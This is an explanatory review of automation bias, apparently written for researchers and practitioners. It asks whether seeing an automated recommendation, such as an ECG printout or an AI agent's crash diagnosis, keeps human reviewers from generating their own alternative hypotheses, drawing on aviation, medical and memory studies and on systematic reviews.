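# Automation bias and the loss of independent hypotheses in people who review algorithmic recommendations

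## What automation bias is, and how losing one's own hypotheses differs from over-reliance

Automation bias is people's tendency to let an automated system's output replace their own search for information and weighing of it. Psychologists described it among airline pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, hiring and the military. Most of these researchers have tested whether people follow the system when it is wrong. A narrower question is whether seeing the system's answer also stops people from thinking of any other.

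A doctor in an emergency department sees a patient who complains of a fluttering heart. The electrocardiograph records the rhythm and prints "atrial fibrillation" above the tracing. In this disorder the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating, and doctors often prescribe a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. The printed diagnosis is a recommendation (or "advice"), meaning an answer or action that an automated system proposes and a reviewer, here the doctor, must accept, change or reject. Extra beats that arise early in the upper chambers can look much the same at a glance, and so can a tracing disturbed by the patient's tremor. Thinking of such explanations is hypothesis generation, a different task from judging an answer that is already on the page. If the doctor thinks of early beats herself, she has an independent alternative, meaning a candidate answer that came from her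 and not from the system.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These figures describe what the clinicians did, but don't show whether they had considered any other rhythm or, if they hadn't, whether the automated diagnosis was the reason.

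### From the cockpit to the clinic

In an early experiment from 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an electronic checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine with the electronic checklist, compared with 25 percent with a traditional one. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed the pilots' errors to the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase later papers still quote. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue can be a message or the absence of one.

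The errors come in two types. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the doctor treats atrial fibrillation because the machine printed it, although the tracing contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the machine prints no warning and the doctor overlooks a disturbance she would have caught on a tracing without the machine's interpretation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both types from an experiment with software that checks prescriptions. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than in a control condition without software. They also acted on false alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent.

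*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of work, describes a direct test of whether people miss more when they have an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge or map position required a button press. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 without it.

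Commission and omission errors may need different remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka found that telling students about both errors beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

Her scoring of the first experiment matters most for the narrower question. She counted any button press on an unprompted event, even the wrong button, as noticing it, and she counted following the aid's instruction as a commission error. This is a sensible way to measure vigilance, but the students had no explanations to come up with, since a gauge was either in its red zone or not. The experiment shows that people with an aid look less, although it could not have shown whether they also think of fewer answers.

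Skitka then asked whether people who make a commission error fail to check other information or check it and discount it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges pointed to the other engine. The students made 18 choices, each with the reliability of both sources stated as a percentage. She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that commission errors arise because people do not check. That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because a doctor at a bedside does not receive contrary evidence in a written scenario that states how accurate it is.

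The scenario also gave the students the alternative answer, the other engine, and the evidence for it. The bias disappeared when they could see both answers. This fits the idea that an aid causes bias by keeping the alternative out of view, though Skitka did not separate the effect of lacking the answer from the effect of lacking the information.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a cue without consulting available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. They hold that both forms require contrary evidence to be available, so a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when nothing on the instruments contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

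### Four neighboring terms

Complacency concerns monitoring. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, describes it as relying on a system without adequately evaluating how well it performs. A doctor who has stopped reading tracings after months of correct printouts is already complacent before the next patient arrives. Researchers differ on where complacency ends and automation bias begins. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which places omission errors under complacency instead of automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

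Anchoring is the tendency of a person's later judgment to stay too close to the first value or answer they saw. That answer can come from a colleague as well as a machine, and an anchored doctor may still have several diagnoses in mind but rank the first one too high.

Confirmation bias starts from the reviewer's own belief. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already presume and ignore evidence against it. This bias can also lead reviewers to follow an algorithm's recommendation more readily when it matches what they believe. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, recount an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias. However, participants relied more on an algorithm's negative verdicts when these concerned members of a negatively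 stereotyped minority, so the problem was a hypothesis they already held.

Premature closure, which means ending the search for explanations once one seems to fit, comes closest to the loss of hypotheses, but a doctor can settle too early on her own first idea as well as on the machine's. Students in Skitka's engine scenario filled out a questionnaire on the need for closure, the wish for any firm answer over ambiguity. More closed-minded students sided with the computer somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). This was the only significant result among five broad personality traits and five closure subscales. It is weak evidence, because ten independent tests would yield at least one such result by chance about 40 percent of the time.

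### What over-reliance leaves out

Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that should have been rejected. Some writers equate it with automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), for example, define the bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Parasuraman and Riley, in their work on the use and misuse of automation, instead treated decision biases as one possible result of over-reliance.

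The original definition of automation bias is ambiguous. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote a version that defines it as the tendency to replace one's own search with the machine's cue, while the 1998 wording of Mosier and colleagues defines it as the errors that result. A doctor who accepts a correct printout without reading the tracing shows the tendency but makes no error.

Neither version mentions hypotheses. A doctor can study the whole ECG tracing carefully and still consider only atrial fibrillation. The table separates which diagnoses the doctor considered from whether the machine was right.

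| | She has an independent alternative | She has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Printout right** | She compares early beats with atrial fibrillation and accepts the printout. No over-reliance. | She accepts the printout with nothing to compare it to. No over-reliance. |
| **Printout wrong** | If she accepts it, over-reliance. If she rejects it, she has another diagnosis to pursue. | If she accepts it, over-reliance. If she rejects it, no over-reliance, but no other diagnosis either. |

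A measure of over-reliance counts only the wrong printouts that a doctor accepts. Both doctors in the top row therefore get a perfect score, although only the one on the left gives a hospital a second opinion on each tracing. A doctor who rejects a wrong printout without knowing what the rhythm is also gets a perfect score, as would a reviewer who rejected every recommendation on principle. A doctor can reject a wrong printout just by checking it. Atrial fibrillation lacks the small regular wave that normally precedes each heartbeat, so finding that wave is reason to doubt a printout of atrial fibrillation, but it doesn't tell her what the rhythm is.

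The doctor at the top right may not be doing anything wrong. If the machine is very accurate and the department is full, accepting its answer and moving on may serve patients well. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a philosophical account by Johnson, in which biases in general are assumptions that reduce the set of hypotheses to a workable size and are often indispensable. The harm depends on how often the machine errs and on whether anyone else will think of the missing diagnosis.

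The distinction matters most where many answers are possible. An investigator who sees a suspect's name on the screen, or an engineer who reviews an AI agent's account of why a program failed, is in much the same position as the doctor. An official who can only approve or refuse a payment is in a different position, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. Even then, the reasons behind the decision can vary, since a fraud flag might reflect fraud, a clerical error or two people with the same name.

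A hiring study suggests that reviewers' decisions and explanations can diverge. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 online participants applicant scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Participants who received ethnically biased scores changed more of them than the others did, yet about 60 percent of those participants did not report a bias when asked directly. These group results do not show how many individuals both corrected scores and failed to report the bias, and participants who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice it.

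### Signs that would show the loss

An empty right-hand column is not yet a loss. A tired doctor might have thought of nothing else on a bare tracing either. To show that the recommendation cost her hypotheses, researchers have to compare reviewers who saw it with similar reviewers who did not, on the same cases, as Skitka did for missed events. Five differences would count as signs:

- **Fewer or less varied candidates.** Reviewers who see the recommendation list fewer possible answers, or only close relatives of the recommended one.
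- **Less information sought.** They order fewer tests, open fewer records or ask fewer questions.
- **Earlier stopping.** They end the search sooner, with relevant evidence still unexamined.
- **A lower standard of evidence.** They accept the recommended answer on grounds that they would have found too weak for an idea of their own.
- **No rival to name.** Asked what else it could be, they have no answer.

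Only the candidate lists and the question about rival diagnoses measure hypotheses directly. A doctor who orders fewer tests may still have three diagnoses in mind and good reason to trust the machine. Asking about rivals also has a weakness, because it may prompt her to think of one that played no part in her decision.

Most studies record reviewers' decisions but not the hypotheses they considered. In the usual experiment, researchers plant a wrong recommendation and count how often reviewers fail to catch it. When reviewers answer both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can also count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Both counts are good evidence of over-reliance, but the claim that recommendations suppress other hypotheses needs separate evidence.

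Asking reviewers whether they considered alternatives will not show whether they have lost their own hypotheses. Macnamara uses Messeri and Crockett's term "illusion of exploratory breadth" for the mistaken belief that one has explored a whole problem after exploring only the part that an AI presented. In her example, a researcher has a language model extract data from an article and believes the study is fully covered, although the supplementary files and the preregistration went unread. She proposes the illusion as a subject for research and reports no data on it. If it is common, the reviewers who have lost the most hypotheses may be among the most confident that they considered everything.

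## Theory: how a displayed answer can keep other answers from coming to mind

Automation researchers have mostly explained automation bias through attention. A doctor who relies on the computer's reading of an electrocardiogram looks less closely at the tracing, so she finds fewer reasons to consider another rhythm. Memory research, most of which doesn't involve machines, suggests that she could study the tracing closely and still think of no other rhythm. The two explanations call for different remedies. Extra time helps a doctor who hasn't looked closely, but it may do little for one who has and still can't think of an alternative.

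### Attention goes to other tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives the best-known account based on attention. In this account, a person doing several tasks at once has to divide attention between the automated task and the manual ones. Because the automation usually works, the person can usually neglect it without harm, and each time nothing goes wrong, neglecting it seems safer. When the system errs, the person either has not looked at the contrary evidence or has looked without taking it in. Both experts and novices are susceptible.

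An emergency doctor with a full waiting room fits this description. She reads the displayed answer, "atrial fibrillation", glances at the tracing and turns to a patient with chest pain. On this account, she loses hypotheses only indirectly. The small wave before each heartbeat would have made her think of early beats, but she did not look long enough to see it. The loss should shrink when she has one patient and no interruptions. If undisturbed reviewers who read everything still come up with fewer answers after seeing a recommendation, competition between tasks cannot explain the loss.

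### Hypotheses come from memory

Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio (2014), in *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making*, list medicine, intelligence analysis, auditing and fault detection in nuclear power plants among the professions that depend on hypothesis generation. In 2008, Thomas, Dougherty and two colleagues had published HyGene, a computer model of hypothesis generation as a kind of remembering.

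*Cost Sensitivity in External Information Search and Hypothesis Testing* (Sahgal, 2025) sets out the model's three principles. Observations act as cues that retrieve hypotheses from long-term memory. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few hypotheses. People then judge how probable a hypothesis is by comparing it with the others in working memory.

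For the doctor, the process would run as follows:

1. She observes the patient's fluttering heart and the uneven tracing.
2. These observations call up memories of similar patients.
3. The memories suggest diagnoses, and the best supported become what the model calls the set of leading contenders.
4. She considers whether any further test or question is worth its cost.
5. If one is, she carries it out, and the result starts the cycle again. If none is, she stops and makes her diagnosis.

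Even when no answer is displayed, people fail to think of some hypotheses. Mehlhorn reports that people tend to come up with hypotheses that were common in their past experience, and that physicians favor the diagnoses most likely given the patient's symptoms. Both habits are sensible, but they make rare diagnoses less likely to come to mind. People who list their own hypotheses also tend to think their lists are much more complete than they are.

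HyGene describes people who produce all their hypotheses themselves, so it has to be extended to cover a displayed answer. The words "atrial fibrillation" are a strong cue for past patients with that condition and may bring them to mind before patients with early beats. The printed diagnosis also takes up some of the limited room in working memory. In the model, a new hypothesis needs a minimum level of activation to join the leading contenders, and the person stops searching after a number of failed retrievals. If the printed diagnosis is strongly activated and raises that minimum, early beats may fall short of it, and the doctor stops searching sooner. Because she judges a diagnosis's probability by comparing it with the others she has in mind, she will also be more confident in atrial fibrillation when she has thought of few alternatives.

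A printout could also affect the decision to stop looking for information. Sahgal gives the model's rule for this:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(g(Δ − θ)))

Here Δ is how much the person expects to gain from more information, θ is the gain they require, and g is how sharply they respond to the difference between the two. When the expected gain equals the required gain, the chance of stopping is 50 percent. With g set at 2, it falls to 12 percent if the expected gain is one unit above the requirement and rises to 88 percent if it is one unit below. A doctor who believes that the printout has settled the matter expects little from another question, so she is likely to stop. If she has not thought of early beats, her expected gain leaves out what she would gain by testing for them.

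### Seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall

Experiments on word lists give a more direct reason to suspect that a displayed answer interferes with memory. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people study lists of words and then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. Those people recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder, even though a reminder ought to help. Psychologists call this effect part-set cuing and have reproduced it many times.

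One explanation is competition. The words on the reminder become easier to recall, so they keep coming up when the person searches memory for the others. Another is inhibition, meaning that the mind actively suppresses the competing words. Anderson and Spellman (1995), in *On the Status of Inhibitory Mechanisms in Cognition*, point out that psychologists can often explain these effects without assuming any suppression. For a reviewer, the difference would show once the recommendation is off the screen. If the displayed diagnosis merely competes with the others, they should come back when the doctor stops thinking about it, whereas suppression could keep them hard to recall even after the display is gone.

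Word-list experiments are a limited guide to diagnosis. The participants had all just studied the same list and knew there were more words to find, whereas a doctor does not know how many diagnoses she has yet to think of. The participants also could not work out the missing words from those on the reminder. A diagnosis, however, can remind a doctor of its usual alternatives, especially if she learned them together as conditions that people confuse. Part-set cuing makes it plausible that a recommendation blocks other answers, but when two diagnoses are a well-known pair, seeing one could help the doctor think of the other.

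### Fault trees and the causes nobody listed

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete, using trees for the event "a car fails to start". One group of mechanics saw a full tree with seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

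If mechanics who saw all seven branches assigned, say, 40 of the 100 cases to the three missing from the short tree, then mechanics who saw the short tree should have added those 40 to "all other problems". *Fault trees* reports that people instead moved only some of the missing cases there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge.

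People also gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two separate branches instead of one. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects.

A recommendation resembles a fault tree with one branch left, and it usually lacks an "all other problems" branch to remind the reviewer that something may be missing. If an AI agent's account of why a program failed lists three possible causes, an engineer who reads it may likewise divide her suspicion among those three.

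The fault-tree result does not by itself show that people failed to think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for it: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, people do not think of the missing causes. Under ambiguity, they think of a cause, such as a dead battery, but file it under a remaining branch, such as the starting system. Under credibility, they assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Only availability is a loss of hypotheses. Credibility is closer to over-reliance, since the person trusts the list. To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and had people generate causes as a separate task. Experiments on recommendations need to separate them too.

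### Why a check needs a rival answer

A reviewer might seem able to do without other hypotheses. She could take the recommended answer, compare it with the evidence and reject it if it doesn't fit. The trouble is that evidence can fit an answer well without supporting it. Bayes's theorem, which Crupi et al. (2009) describe as a common framework for judging what a finding shows about a set of hypotheses, makes this precise. For two hypotheses it reads:

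posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B before the finding, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs when A is true, divided by how often it occurs when B is true.

Suppose a patient has either atrial fibrillation or early beats, and the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of atrial fibrillation, which gives it a probability of 75 percent. (All figures here are invented.) The patient complains of a fluttering heart, which occurs in 80 percent of patients with either condition. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/80, or 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Fluttering does fit atrial fibrillation, but it gives no reason to believe the printout.

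Suppose the doctor asks whether the patient feels single thumps with normal beating in between, and that 20 percent of patients with atrial fibrillation and 90 percent of those with early beats report this. If the patient says yes, the odds of atrial fibrillation become 3 × 20/90, or 2 to 3, and its probability drops from 75 to 40 percent. If the patient says no, the probability rises to 96 percent. In this example, a doctor who always accepts the printout is right 75 percent of the time, while one who asks the question and then chooses the more probable diagnosis is right 82.5 percent of the time.

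A doctor who has not thought of early beats has no reason to ask about single thumps. She will still catch some wrong printouts by looking for the missing wave, but she will also collect findings like the fluttering, each of which may make her more confident without helping her judge whether the printout is right.

People can know an alternative hypothesis well and still neglect it, as experiments in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis* (McKenzie, 1998) indicate. Participants learned to diagnose two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. Coughing occurred in 85 percent of patients with either illness, while dizziness occurred in 85 percent of puneria patients and 15 percent of zymosis patients. Some participants learned to tell the two illnesses apart, while others learned each one separately, by comparison with patients who did not have it. When a new patient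 had to have one illness or the other, those who had learned each illness separately tended to ignore or underweight the alternative. They considered it more when McKenzie made a simple change to how he asked about their confidence. If this carries over to clinics, a doctor trained to distinguish atrial fibrillation from early beats should be less likely to neglect the alternative than a doctor who studied them in separate chapters.

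Reviewing a recommendation may also raise confidence in it directly. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews studies in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility and afterward thought it more likely to be true. The paper proposes that people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence, and that any task requiring this assumption is enough to raise confidence. Checking whether a printout fits the tracing requires the same assumption.

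It's less clear whether people trust a supplied hypothesis more than their own. In a 1994 study by Koehler, people who came up with their own answer to an open question, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture, were less confident in it than people who only evaluated that answer. Other experimenters found the reverse when participants either picked a hypothesis or had a computer pick one for them. Given equivalent evidence, participants rated a hypothesis as more probable when they had picked it themselves. Coming up with an answer may bring competing answers to mind in a way that picking a hypothesis does not. *Self vs. Other-Generated Hypotheses in Scientific Discovery* adds that a supplied hypothesis could affect how plausible people find it, how skeptical they are, and how they test it. A reviewer who distrusts a machine might therefore test its answer more rigorously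 than her own.

### What a second opinion is worth

Organizations often add a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. How many mistakes get through depends on how often the reviewer fails on the cases where the system has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(system fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the system failed)

If a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a reviewer misses 20 percent of its errors, 2 percent of all cases end in an undetected error. If seeing the system's answer raises her miss rate to 60 percent, that share rises to 6 percent. Three times as many errors get through, although her skill and the system's accuracy have not changed. If she accepted every wrong answer, the share would be 10 percent, the same as with no review.

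Seeing the system's answer is only one reason a reviewer might be wrong on the same tracings as the system. Another is that some tracings are hard for everyone. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and the system is wrong on 2 percent of the easy ones and 18 percent of the hard ones, an average of 10 percent. The reviewer, working alone, is wrong on 4 percent of the easy ones and 36 percent of the hard ones, an average of 20 percent. Even if neither sees the other's answer, both are wrong on 3.3 percent of tracings, instead of the 2 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. The reviewer therefore misses about a third of the system's errors without having seen its answers. A hospital that finds its doctors missing a third of the system's errors can't conclude, without a comparison group, that the displayed answers misled them.

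The formula also leaves out correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If she overturns 5 percent of the system's correct answers, she adds errors in 4.5 percent of all cases. With undetected errors in another 2 percent of cases, the total error rate is 6.5 percent, which is lower than the system's 10 percent alone. If undetected errors rise to 6 percent, the total is 10.5 percent, and the hospital would make fewer errors using the system without her.

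Some evidence suggests that people and current AI systems fail on different cases. *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that clinicians and language models tend to miss different things. In the simulation it describes, groups that combined physicians and models diagnosed more accurately than individual clinicians, single models, or groups made up of only one or the other. Because the simulation pooled answers, it did not test what happens when a physician reads the model's answer before forming her own. But it does show how much accuracy can be gained from independent answers, and so how much could be lost when the model's answer is displayed first.

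### Breast screening and the other ways to miss something

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that the reader may have overlooked. Its designers meant the marks as prompts to look again, with no diagnostic meaning. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) draws on its authors' study of readers who used such software. Earlier studies had found that on average the software either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues' analyses showed that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others, effects that can cancel out in an average.

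The increase in errors did not depend on trust. Some readers were affected although they said that they mistrusted the software. Alberdi and colleagues therefore reject complacency as a general explanation and describe three more specific ways in which a reader might miss a cancer when the software has not marked it:

- **Reduced search.** The reader stops before examining the whole image.
- **Prompts as diagnoses.** The reader had decided to recall the woman, sees no mark and changes her mind, which the procedure forbids.
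- **A raised threshold.** The reader sees a moderately suspicious area and would have recalled the woman without the software, but now wants stronger evidence because there is no mark.

Of the three mechanisms, only reduced search keeps the reader from seeing the area. In the other two, she sees it and decides against it, which is over-reliance at most. Signal detection measures can help to identify a raised threshold because they measure how well people tell cases apart and how readily they raise an alarm separately.

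Software can also cause readers to miss cancers even when they don't rely on it. Readers want to explain each false mark to themselves, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. A correct mark in a cluster of obviously false ones may also look false, leading the reader to dismiss a cancer the software found. Such misses are not automation bias, but they look the same in a simple count of missed cancers. Alberdi and colleagues based their account partly on deduction from their own study and earlier literature, and they describe it as probably incomplete.

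Breast screening is closer to monitoring than to open-ended diagnosis. The reader looks for abnormalities and then decides whether to recall the patient, so there are few hypotheses to lose. The findings apply most readily to people who watch for alerts, such as staff who monitor an AI agent's activity through flagged events. For an investigator who must think of suspects that no system has named, the memory research is a better guide, even though its experiments used simpler tasks.

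### When it makes sense not to search

A reviewer often shouldn't look for other answers, though the argument so far has assumed that she should. Alberdi and colleagues use the term "normative reliance" for cases where a rational person would rely on the tool. For example, software might check images from 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and mark nine of the ten cancers and half of the 990 healthy images. Of the 496 unmarked images, one would show a cancer. The chance of cancer in an unmarked image is therefore about 1 in 500, down from 1 in 100 before the software was used, so a reader with limited time has good reason to spend less of it on unmarked images. She will be more likely to miss that one cancer than she would be without the software, but she may miss fewer cancers overall.

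McKenzie reports that in his earlier computer simulations, strategies that ignored or underweighted rival hypotheses generally did surprisingly well, although their accuracy fell dramatically under certain conditions. Being given hypotheses can also help. In *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks*, 108 undergraduates tried to discover rules after they, the experimenter, other participants or no one had generated hypotheses. Those who received the experimenter's hypotheses tested them best. That experiment is closer to hypothesis-driven support, where a system shows the case for several answers and recommends none, than to a printed diagnosis.

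Whether to search depends on error rates and costs. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d the probability that a search will catch and correct it if it is, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the search. If searching never leads the reviewer to reject a correct answer, it pays when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI agent gives an engineer an explanation for a program crash. If she spends 30 minutes looking for other causes, she catches half of the wrong explanations. A wrong fix wastes ten hours. Searching therefore saves time on average if the agent is wrong more than 10 percent of the time. If searching also leads her to reject 2 percent of correct explanations, and each rejection wastes ten hours, that threshold rises to about 13.5 percent.

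The doctor's figures could be different. If a wrong diagnosis does 1,000 times as much harm as spending a minute on one more question, and the question catches half of the errors, asking is worthwhile if the printout is wrong more than 0.2 percent of the time. This assumes that the question never leads the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis, and that the minute isn't taken from someone who needs it more.

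A check can also be useless when the system is accurate enough. In the earlier example, a yes to the question about single thumps changed the doctor's diagnosis because the probability of atrial fibrillation started at 75 percent. Had it started at 95 percent, a yes would have lowered it only to 81 percent, and she would still diagnose atrial fibrillation if both mistakes are equally bad. The answer can change her decision only if the starting probability is below about 82 percent.

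People seem to take such costs into account. Sahgal had 119 students diagnose invented diseases in a computer game that paid 1,000 game dollars for a correct diagnosis and deducted 500 for a wrong one. Tests cost between 120 and 320, so the most expensive test was worth buying only if it raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 21 percentage points, and the cheapest only if it raised it by more than 8. The students responded both to how informative a test was and to what it cost. Stopping early therefore doesn't prove bias. But these students had learned over hundreds of practice rounds which diseases were possible, so they could judge what a test was worth. A reviewer who no longer has a hypothesis in mind can't judge the worth of tests that bear on it.

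The inequality also shows how losing hypotheses can weaken the case for searching. If the agent's explanation keeps other causes from coming to the engineer's mind, her search will catch fewer errors. If d falls from 50 to 20 percent, the break-even error rate rises from 10 to 25 percent. With an agent that is wrong 15 percent of the time, searching is then no longer worthwhile, though it would have been if she could still think of other causes. Her decision to accept the explanation might be rational, but only because seeing it made her worse at finding errors.

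The reviewer must also know p for the case in front of her. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that people often misjudge it because they neglect base rates, or how common a condition is. Suppose a machine detects 90 percent of atrial fibrillation cases and wrongly reports the disorder in 10 percent of other patients. If 50 patients in 1,000 have the disorder, the machine reports it correctly in 45 and wrongly in 95. A doctor who thinks "detects 90 percent" means that a positive printout is 90 percent likely to be right will defer to it, although about two in three positive printouts are wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue from existing research on judgment and propose a prototype to test the idea.

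An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of patients. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool may lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. Similarly, a printout might be wrong 1 percent of the time overall but 20 percent of the time in patients with a tremor. Deferring to it could be reasonable for most patients but a mistake for those with a tremor, and the doctor can make that distinction only if it occurs to her that a tremor might explain the tracing.

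## What the systematic reviews count

To decide whether a human reviewer is worth having, an organization needs to know how much more often reviewers miss a system's errors after seeing its answer. The obvious source for that figure is systematic reviews, which collect the studies that meet criteria set in advance. Systematic reviews of automation bias give estimates and list many factors that make the bias worse, but nearly all of this concerns whether people followed wrong advice rather than which other answers they had in mind.

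### One estimate from four trials

Later reviews build on Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*. Goddard's doctoral thesis (2012), *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, contains the longer version. She asked how common the bias is, what affects it and how to avoid it. She searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 and narrowed 13,821 papers to 74, most of them from health care and aviation and all of them older than current AI systems. Few of the researchers had set out to measure how wrong advice affects decisions, and they rarely stated how accurate the software was.

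Goddard combined four health care trials. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the comparison group also had orders to follow. Across the four trials, errors were 26 percent more frequent with the wrong computer advice than without it (risk ratio 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

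In raw counts, participants made 231 errors in 427 decisions (54 percent) with the computer and 172 in 407 (42 percent) without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. Most of the errors made with the computer would therefore probably have happened without it, as expected if the tracings that computers misread are also hard for doctors.

The interval is probably too narrow. Hillson's trial, which has the most weight, contributes 120 decisions, but these came from 40 doctors who each read three misleading tracings. One doctor's answers tend to resemble each other, so the 120 decisions carry less information than answers from 120 different doctors would. The ratio also depends on how hard the cases are. On one of Hillson's tracings, 17 of the 19 doctors without a computer report made the same error on their own. Even if every doctor with the report had followed it, the risk ratio for that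 tracing would have been only 1.12.

Goddard considers right-to-wrong switches the clearest measure of the bias, because a person who agrees with wrong advice may have already held the same wrong view. In four studies, such switches occurred in 6 to 11 percent of cases. These percentages understate the risk because they include cases in which the doctor didn't start with the right answer. In Berner's study, doctors switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one in 21 of 272 cases, or 8 percent. They had started with the right diagnosis in only 151 cases, so the rate among those is 14 percent. The same correction raises Friedman's 6 percent to about 15 percent and Westbrook's 7 percent to about 24 percent.

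However, none of these figures comes with a comparison group. Doctors may also drop a right answer when they reconsider a case without a computer. In the fourth study, by McKibbon, clinicians chose which electronic resources to consult rather than reviewing a recommendation. The tools also helped clinicians. In Westbrook's study, the share of right answers rose from 29 to 50 percent.

### Why pooled rates mislead

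The same behavior can produce very different rates, depending on what researchers count. Suppose 100 doctors read a tracing alone and then see a printout that wrongly gives "atrial fibrillation". If the tracing is hard, 40 of them have already made that mistake, and if it is easy, 20 have. In both cases a quarter of the doctors who were right switch to the printed answer, and nobody else changes their mind. (These figures are invented.)

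| Measure | Hard tracing | Easy tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who agree with the wrong printout | 55% | 40% |
| Risk ratio, after the printout versus before | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Right-to-wrong switches, as a share of all doctors | 15% | 20% |
| Right-to-wrong switches, as a share of doctors who were right | 25% | 25% |

The bias is stronger on the hard tracing, stronger on the easy one, or the same on both, depending on the row, so an average across studies that use different rows has no clear meaning.

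Real studies differ even more because they also use different comparisons. The earlier figure that doctors accepted a quarter of wrong atrial fibrillation diagnoses comes from Bogun's study, which is one of Goddard's 74 but had no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch that compared how accurately radiologists read mammograms when the suggested category was right and when it was wrong. That difference in accuracy combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, so it can't be compared with a risk ratio for wrong advice versus no advice.

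The results also differ by type of error. Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors, whereas a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues found an omission error rate of 55 percent and no commission errors. *Decision support and automation bias*, a preliminary report from 2011 on Goddard's review, concluded that the bias was significant but "not well defined".

Newer studies have not settled on one measure either. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) searched four databases for experiments published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025. They added studies from reference lists and their own files, for a total of 35 studies and 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single experiment. They asked what causes the bias, whether it occurs with other biases, and whether explanations, knowledge of AI or individual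 differences affect it. They did not pool the results.

Most of these experiments measured agreement with wrong recommendations. Others counted how often people changed their answer completely to match the AI, or calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

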